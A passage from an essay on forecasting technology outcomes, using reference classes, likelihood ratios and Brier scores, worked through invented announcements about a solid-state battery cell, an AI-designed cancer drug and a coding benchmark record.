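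1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is one in a million, the chance of at least one serious attack is about 10% with 100,000 people and 63% with a million. A million people is under half a percent of American adults, too few to show up clearly in most adoption surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore a reason to lower forecasts of national output, but little reason to lower forecasts about the first serious attack.

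The formula doesn't make every danger imminent, because *q* has to cover the person's skill and money as well as their intentions, and whether the model is good enough to work outside a demonstration. If the harm requires building or growing something, every physical step still takes time, as it does in drug development. The estimate of *q* will usually be a guess, so the formula is more useful for showing how the risk grows with the number of people who have access than for calculating a probability.

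These delays, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 unless the table gives another starting point, show how far apart the endpoints are.

| Endpoint | Delay so far |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff use a new model | None, since they start before its release |
| Anyone can download a model of similar ability | 3 to 10 months after the closed model |
| Half of working-age Americans have used generative AI | About two and a half years |
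| More than half of workers use it for most kinds of task | Not reached by May 2026 |
| National statistics clearly show higher output per hour because of it | Not reached after four years |

Some forecasts need two of these delays. A single early user can be enough for an attack, but protection has to reach everyone who might be attacked. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open-weight model turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Users' safety then depended on whether the fix or the attack reached them first. A forecast of the total damage would therefore combine the attackers' short delay with the much longer delay of the organisations slowest to update their software.

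## Three announcements forecast step by step

Suppose three announcements appear on December 5, 2026. A start-up reports a record solid-state battery cell, a small company gives an AI-designed cancer drug to its first patient, and an AI developer's new model sets a record on a coding benchmark. All three are invented, but each resembles real news from 2026. The forecasts run to December 2028 and December 2036. They use the formula *p* × *F*(*t*), where *p* is the share of cases that ever succeed and *F*(*t*) is the share of those successes that arrive by time *t*. Adjusting the result for the details of a case requires another tool.

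### Updating with a likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* is how often a piece of evidence appears in cases that will succeed, divided by how often it appears in cases that will fail. Of 1,000 drug programmes entering Phase I, about 67 will win approval. Suppose an early result appears in 60% of the programmes that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. It will then appear in about 40 successes and 187 failures, so a programme with that result has a 40 in 227 chance of approval, or about 18%.

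Using *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, gives the same answer more quickly. A prior of 6.7% is odds of 0.067 / 0.933 = 0.072. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.215, and 0.215 / 1.215 converts those odds back to a probability of 18%. Multiplying the probability by 3 gives 20%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for likely events. A drug entering Phase III has a 50% chance, and tripling that gives 150%, while the odds method gives 75%.

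An accurate ratio is harder to find than to use. A confident press release has a ratio near 1, because companies whose drugs will fail write confident press releases too. Human genetics offers one of the few measured examples. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to launch if genetic studies linked their target gene to the disease. The advantage was greatest in Phases II and III.

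The 2.6 is a ratio of success rates, so it has to be converted to a likelihood ratio. Between 4% and 5% of the programmes had genetic support. If 6.7% of all programmes succeed, about 16% of the supported ones do and about 6% of the rest. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which is close to 2.6 only because success is rare.

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new, so three news stories about one laboratory test count as one piece of evidence.

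### A record solid-state cell

The start-up says that an outside laboratory measured 520 Wh/kg in its all-solid cell, and that a carmaker has signed an agreement to develop it. Johnson reports that CATL is aiming for 500 Wh/kg, so the figure is plausible as a record.

**Endpoint.** The forecast comes true if, by the deadline, the public in at least one country can buy a passenger car that runs on this company's cells, and an outside laboratory that opens one of the cells finds no liquid in it. The second condition is needed because a looser endpoint, "a company mass-produces a solid-state battery", may already have been met. Evertiq's *ProLogium startar massproduktion av solid-state-batteri* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company ProLogium says it has started mass production of a 381 Wh/kg solid-state battery. Whether that counts depends on what the forecaster accepts as solid-state.

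One reference class is clean-energy start-ups. Gaddy and colleagues followed a group of them after 2007, and fewer than 10% returned their investors' money. Profit isn't the same as deployment, so 10% is only a rough estimate of *p*. I estimate the delay from two battery types. Lithium-ion took about 22 years from its 1986 prototype to the Tesla Roadster, and CATL's sodium-ion cell took about five from its announcement to a mass-produced car. One of the two arrived within ten years, so *F*(10) is about 50%, and *F*(2) is unlikely to exceed 2%. Multiplying *p* by *F* gives a deployment probability of 0.2% by 2028 and 5% by 2036.

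The other class is the pre-commercial designs in the IEA's catalogue, which have about a 10% chance of moving up one readiness level each year. *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* (Popa, 2026) reports that CATL rates solid-state technology at level 4 out of 9. If the start-up's cell is also at level 4, it has five levels to climb, and at 10% a year its chance of doing so within ten years is under 1%.

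**Evidence.** The record adds little, because most battery start-ups that raise money have an impressive cell to show. The carmaker's agreement is better evidence, but Envia had one with General Motors, and Envia's cell failed. If such agreements are twice as common among eventual successes as among failures, *p* in the start-up class rises from 10% to 18%, and the ten-year chance rises to 9%. The catalogue class stays at about 1%. Neither class is clearly better, so the forecast is their simple average, 5% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 12%.

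The forecast differs greatly if the claim is about the capability, so that any company's all-solid cell counts. Toyota, BYD, CATL and Samsung SDI all plan production or a first car by 2028. Given how often companies in this field miss their dates, suppose each has only a 25% chance of having its cells in a car on sale by December 2028. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 68%. Because they share manufacturing problems, 60% is a more sensible estimate, with a range from 40% to 80%. The estimate for 2036 is about 95%. The start-up's announcement barely affects either estimate.

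### An AI-designed cancer drug enters Phase I

Cancer is a realistic choice of disease, since about half the studies of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

The endpoint is FDA approval of this molecule for any type of cancer by the deadline. Accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on preliminary evidence, counts.

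Cancer drug programmes have a 4.7% likelihood of approval, but that rate is per programme, so it understates the chance of approval for a molecule that its company may test against several cancers.

A reference class of whole drugs fits better. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* followed 120 cancer drugs, of which 13 (10.8%) won a first approval within eight years. The success rate was 19.4% for the 31 drugs from large companies and 7.9% for the other 89, which are closer to a small company's drug. The 7.9% rate is based on only seven approvals, so its interval runs from about 4% to 16%.

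**Delay.** *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from the application to begin human testing to approval for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Among cancer and blood drugs, the median was 6.3 years for the three quarters that used an FDA programme for speeding up development, and 7.7 years for the rest. Those figures put *F*(10) at nearly 80%. IQVIA's median of ten years for all drugs in 2025 puts it at 50%. A middle value of 65% is reasonable, because trials have become slower but cancer drugs tend to be quicker than average.

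The programme class therefore gives 4.7% × 0.65, or 3%, by 2036. The whole-drug class's 7.9% already covers a fixed period of eight years, so it needs no such multiplication. Allowing for a few approvals in years nine and ten raises it to about 9%.

AI programmes have shown an advantage only in Phase I, where 75% passed, compared with 47.3% of all programmes. Counting half of that advantage is reasonable because the AI group was small and the two rates come from different databases. This adjustment multiplies both estimates by about 1.3, to 4% and 12%. The average is 8%, with a range from 3% to 15%.

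The chance is about 0.1% by December 2028. Even among the cancer and blood drugs that used a faster route, three quarters took more than 4.7 years.

The lack of any approved AI-discovered drug should not lower these figures much. IntuitionLabs describes a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II, so nearly all were too early in testing to have been approved.

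An approved drug may also have limited value. Of the 13 approved drugs in the 120-drug study, only four had at least intermediate value on the American Society of Clinical Oncology's scale. If the same share applied here, the chance that a drug with at least that much value would be approved by 2036 would be about 2.5%.

### A record on a coding benchmark

The developer says that its new model passes the hidden tests on 85% of a benchmark's tasks, five percentage points above the previous best. Before using the number, a forecaster has to find out how the benchmark works. A record on an index can be especially hard to interpret. The coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* weights three benchmarks equally, and one of them consists of technical questions and answers, so a model could set a record without writing better code.

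**First use.** This step is complete when a company other than the developer publicly confirms putting code from this model into a product it sells. That is almost certain within weeks for models that go on general release. The main risk is that the developer or a government holds the model back, as the US government did for a time with Claude Fable 5. The forecast is therefore 97% by 2028 and about 98% within ten years. Grouping the model with those that face restrictions might lower the 2028 forecast to 90%.

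**Work accepted after review.** If the accepted share is 45%, maintainers would accept about 39% of the new model's first attempts (range 30% to 49%). Harder tests of the best models in autumn 2026 give similar results. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 38.8%, on problems from companies' private code. Specific Labs ran the benchmark itself, and with only ten tasks, one unusual task could change the score by several points.

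A forecast needs an event that may or may not happen, so an estimate of today's acceptance rate isn't enough. A suitable event would be the publication, by the deadline, of a blind study of 100 or more new tasks in which reviewers accept the best available model's first attempts at least 80% as often as human changes. On METR's adjusted figures, the new model would be at about 49%. If nobody publishes such a study, the forecaster should cancel the question instead of scoring it as a failure.

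One reference class for this event is AI benchmarks, where the best models often get close to the maximum score within two years. That suggests about 85% by 2028 and 98% by 2036. Another is driverless cars, which took 5 to 13 years to go from a convincing demonstration to a public service, depending on which demonstration is counted. That suggests about 15% by 2028 and 60% by 2036. Code is much closer to the benchmark class, because a developer can test a corrected model within days and a rejected change rarely hurts anyone. Giving benchmarks four times the weight of driverless cars yields 71% by 2028, with a range of 45% to 90%, and 90% by 2036.

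**Use by most firms.** Most businesses write no software, and no survey gives a good count of those that use AI to write it. A workable endpoint is more than half of American businesses using AI for any purpose, as measured by the US Census Bureau's survey. Counting any use can only make the estimate higher than counting coding alone. The endpoint has to name its source because Ramp's payment data already put the share above half, while the Census figure was 18% in December 2025.

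If firms followed the same curve as individual Americans, with a speed of 0.5 per year, the Census figure would reach 50% around the end of 2028, or in the second half of 2029 with a ceiling of 75%. Based on this fast class, the probability of reaching 50% is about 35% by December 2028 and 95% by December 2036. The slower class is older technologies that firms and households had to buy and fit into their lives or work. By December 2036 ChatGPT will be 14 years old. Of personal computers, electric motors in factories and new steelmaking equipment, at most the steelmaking equipment had reached half of its market within 14 years, so this class gives a probability of about 1% by 2028 and 30% by 2036. Averaging the two classes gives 18% by 2028 and 62% by 2036.

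For this last endpoint, a benchmark record of 85% instead of 80% has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because few firms are waiting for five more points.

The table gives all the forecasts, with the ten-year figure that each class would produce alone.

| Endpoint | By December 2028 | By December 2036 | Ten-year figure by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on sale with the start-up's all-solid cells | 0.2% (0–1%) | 5% (1–12%) | 1% or 9% |
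| Car on sale with anyone's all-solid cells | 60% (40–80%) | 95% (85–99%) | Not split by class |
| FDA approval of the AI-designed drug | 0.1% (0–0.5%) | 8% (3–15%) | 4% or 12% |
| Another company sells a product with the model's code | 97% (90–99%) | 98% (92–99%) | 92% or 99% |
| Reviewers accept AI changes at least 80% as often as human ones | 71% (45–90%) | 90% (70–98%) | 60% or 98% |
| Most American businesses use AI | 18% (3–40%) | 62% (30–95%) | 30% or 95% |

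The ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. Changing the reference class changes the forecast for the start-up's cell by a factor of nine, but both values are small. It changes the forecast for American businesses by 65 percentage points, so a better reference class would help most there.

### Mistakes that change the answer

METR's correction applies to scores from automatic tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that aims to measure whether open-source maintainers would merge the code, using grading criteria the maintainers set. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it. Multiplying that score by an accepted share of 45% gives 20%, but this counts the maintainers' standards twice. The 45.5% isn't an acceptance rate either, because each solution earns a weighted score on many criteria, or zero if it fails an essential one.

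The same mistake is possible with the other two announcements. Multiplying the 7.9% figure for cancer drugs by *F*(8) would count the delay twice. Lowering the start-up's 10% because battery factories are hard to run would also be double counting, since the 10% already reflects the many companies in the class that failed for that reason.

In the 120-drug study, the approval rate was 10.8% overall, 7.9% for drugs from smaller sponsors, and 7.0% for drugs that the researchers classed as novel. Applying both reductions to a novel drug from a small sponsor gives about 5%, but this could count part of the same effect twice, because smaller sponsors may develop a larger share of the novel drugs. A forecaster who doesn't know the approval rate for novel drugs from smaller sponsors should apply only the larger reduction and widen the range to allow for the other.

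**Mistaking a discontinued product for a failed capability.** AI-discovered drugs have had some well-known failures. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug whose developers stopped work on it after Phase I although it had looked safe, and notes that companies often make such decisions for commercial reasons.

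One failed drug is weak evidence about how often AI-designed drugs succeed. Suppose a forecaster considers success rates of 7% and 14% equally likely. A failure is almost equally probable under the two rates (93% and 86%), so it lowers the chance that the higher rate is right only from 50% to 48%. An approval would instead raise that chance from 50% to 67%.

A discount measured on old models may not fit a new one. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. If the share of passing PRs accepted has since risen from 45% to 70%, the estimate for the new model rises from 39% to 60%, but the share could also have fallen. Benchmarks change too. If a benchmark drops the overly strict tests described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the same model will score higher, and the old discount won't fit the new scores.

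### Milestones that should trigger a revision

A forecaster should write down in advance which events will change the forecast, because bad news is easy to explain away after it arrives.

| Forecast | Milestone | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up's cell | The company makes cells of about 100 ampere-hours on a pilot line, with most of them fit for sale | Raise, since manufacturing is the main obstacle |
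| Start-up's cell | The carmaker ends the agreement | Return to the 10% start-up rate or lower |
| Anyone's all-solid cell | No car on sale by December 2028 | Lower the 2036 figure from 95% to about 88% |
| AI-designed drug | Phase II begins | Start again from the rate for cancer drugs entering Phase II |
| AI-designed drug | No Phase II trial by the end of 2029 | Lower sharply |
| Accepted code | A major new model appears, or a new blind review | Measure the accepted share again |
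| Most businesses | Census figure for December 2027 | Near 37% supports the fast class, and below 27% the slow one |

The 88% follows from the earlier forecasts, which gave a 60% chance that an all-solid car would be on sale by 2028 and a 95% chance by 2036. That leaves a 40% chance that none is on sale by 2028, and a 35% chance that the first arrives after 2028 but by 2036. Dividing 35 by 40 gives about 88%. A forecaster who finds that figure too high should lower the original 95% now.

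When the drug enters Phase II, the forecaster should also drop the allowance for AI design, because it rests only on Phase I results. Phase I usually takes several months, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so three years without a Phase II trial would suggest the company had lost interest or run out of money.

Other companies' announcements can matter more than the start-up's own. If Toyota delayed its first solid-state car because of a problem with the solid material, the start-up would probably face a similar problem. A delay caused by low demand for expensive cars would be weaker evidence about the cell.

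### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

The three uncertain forecasts for December 2028 are 60% for an all-solid car from anyone, 71% for accepted code and 18% for use by most businesses. If the first two events happen and the third does not, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.40² = 0.160, 0.29² = 0.084 and 0.18² = 0.032, which average 0.092. A bolder forecaster who had said 95%, 95% and 5% would have an average of 0.0025.

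Suppose the code forecast fails instead, with the other outcomes unchanged. The cautious forecaster's score rises to 0.232, and the bold one's to 0.303. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so over many questions a forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe.

Easy questions improve a forecaster's average score without any extra skill. The two-year forecasts for the start-up's cell and the AI-designed drug will almost certainly score close to 0, and adding them to the first example lowers the average from 0.092 to 0.055. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Three outcomes also give very little evidence of anyone's ability, and two of these depend on the same progress in AI. A forecaster who wants useful feedback before 2036 needs dozens of questions with short deadlines, such as whether the drug's Phase II trial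 begins by 2028 or whether the start-up ships test cells to its carmaker on time.
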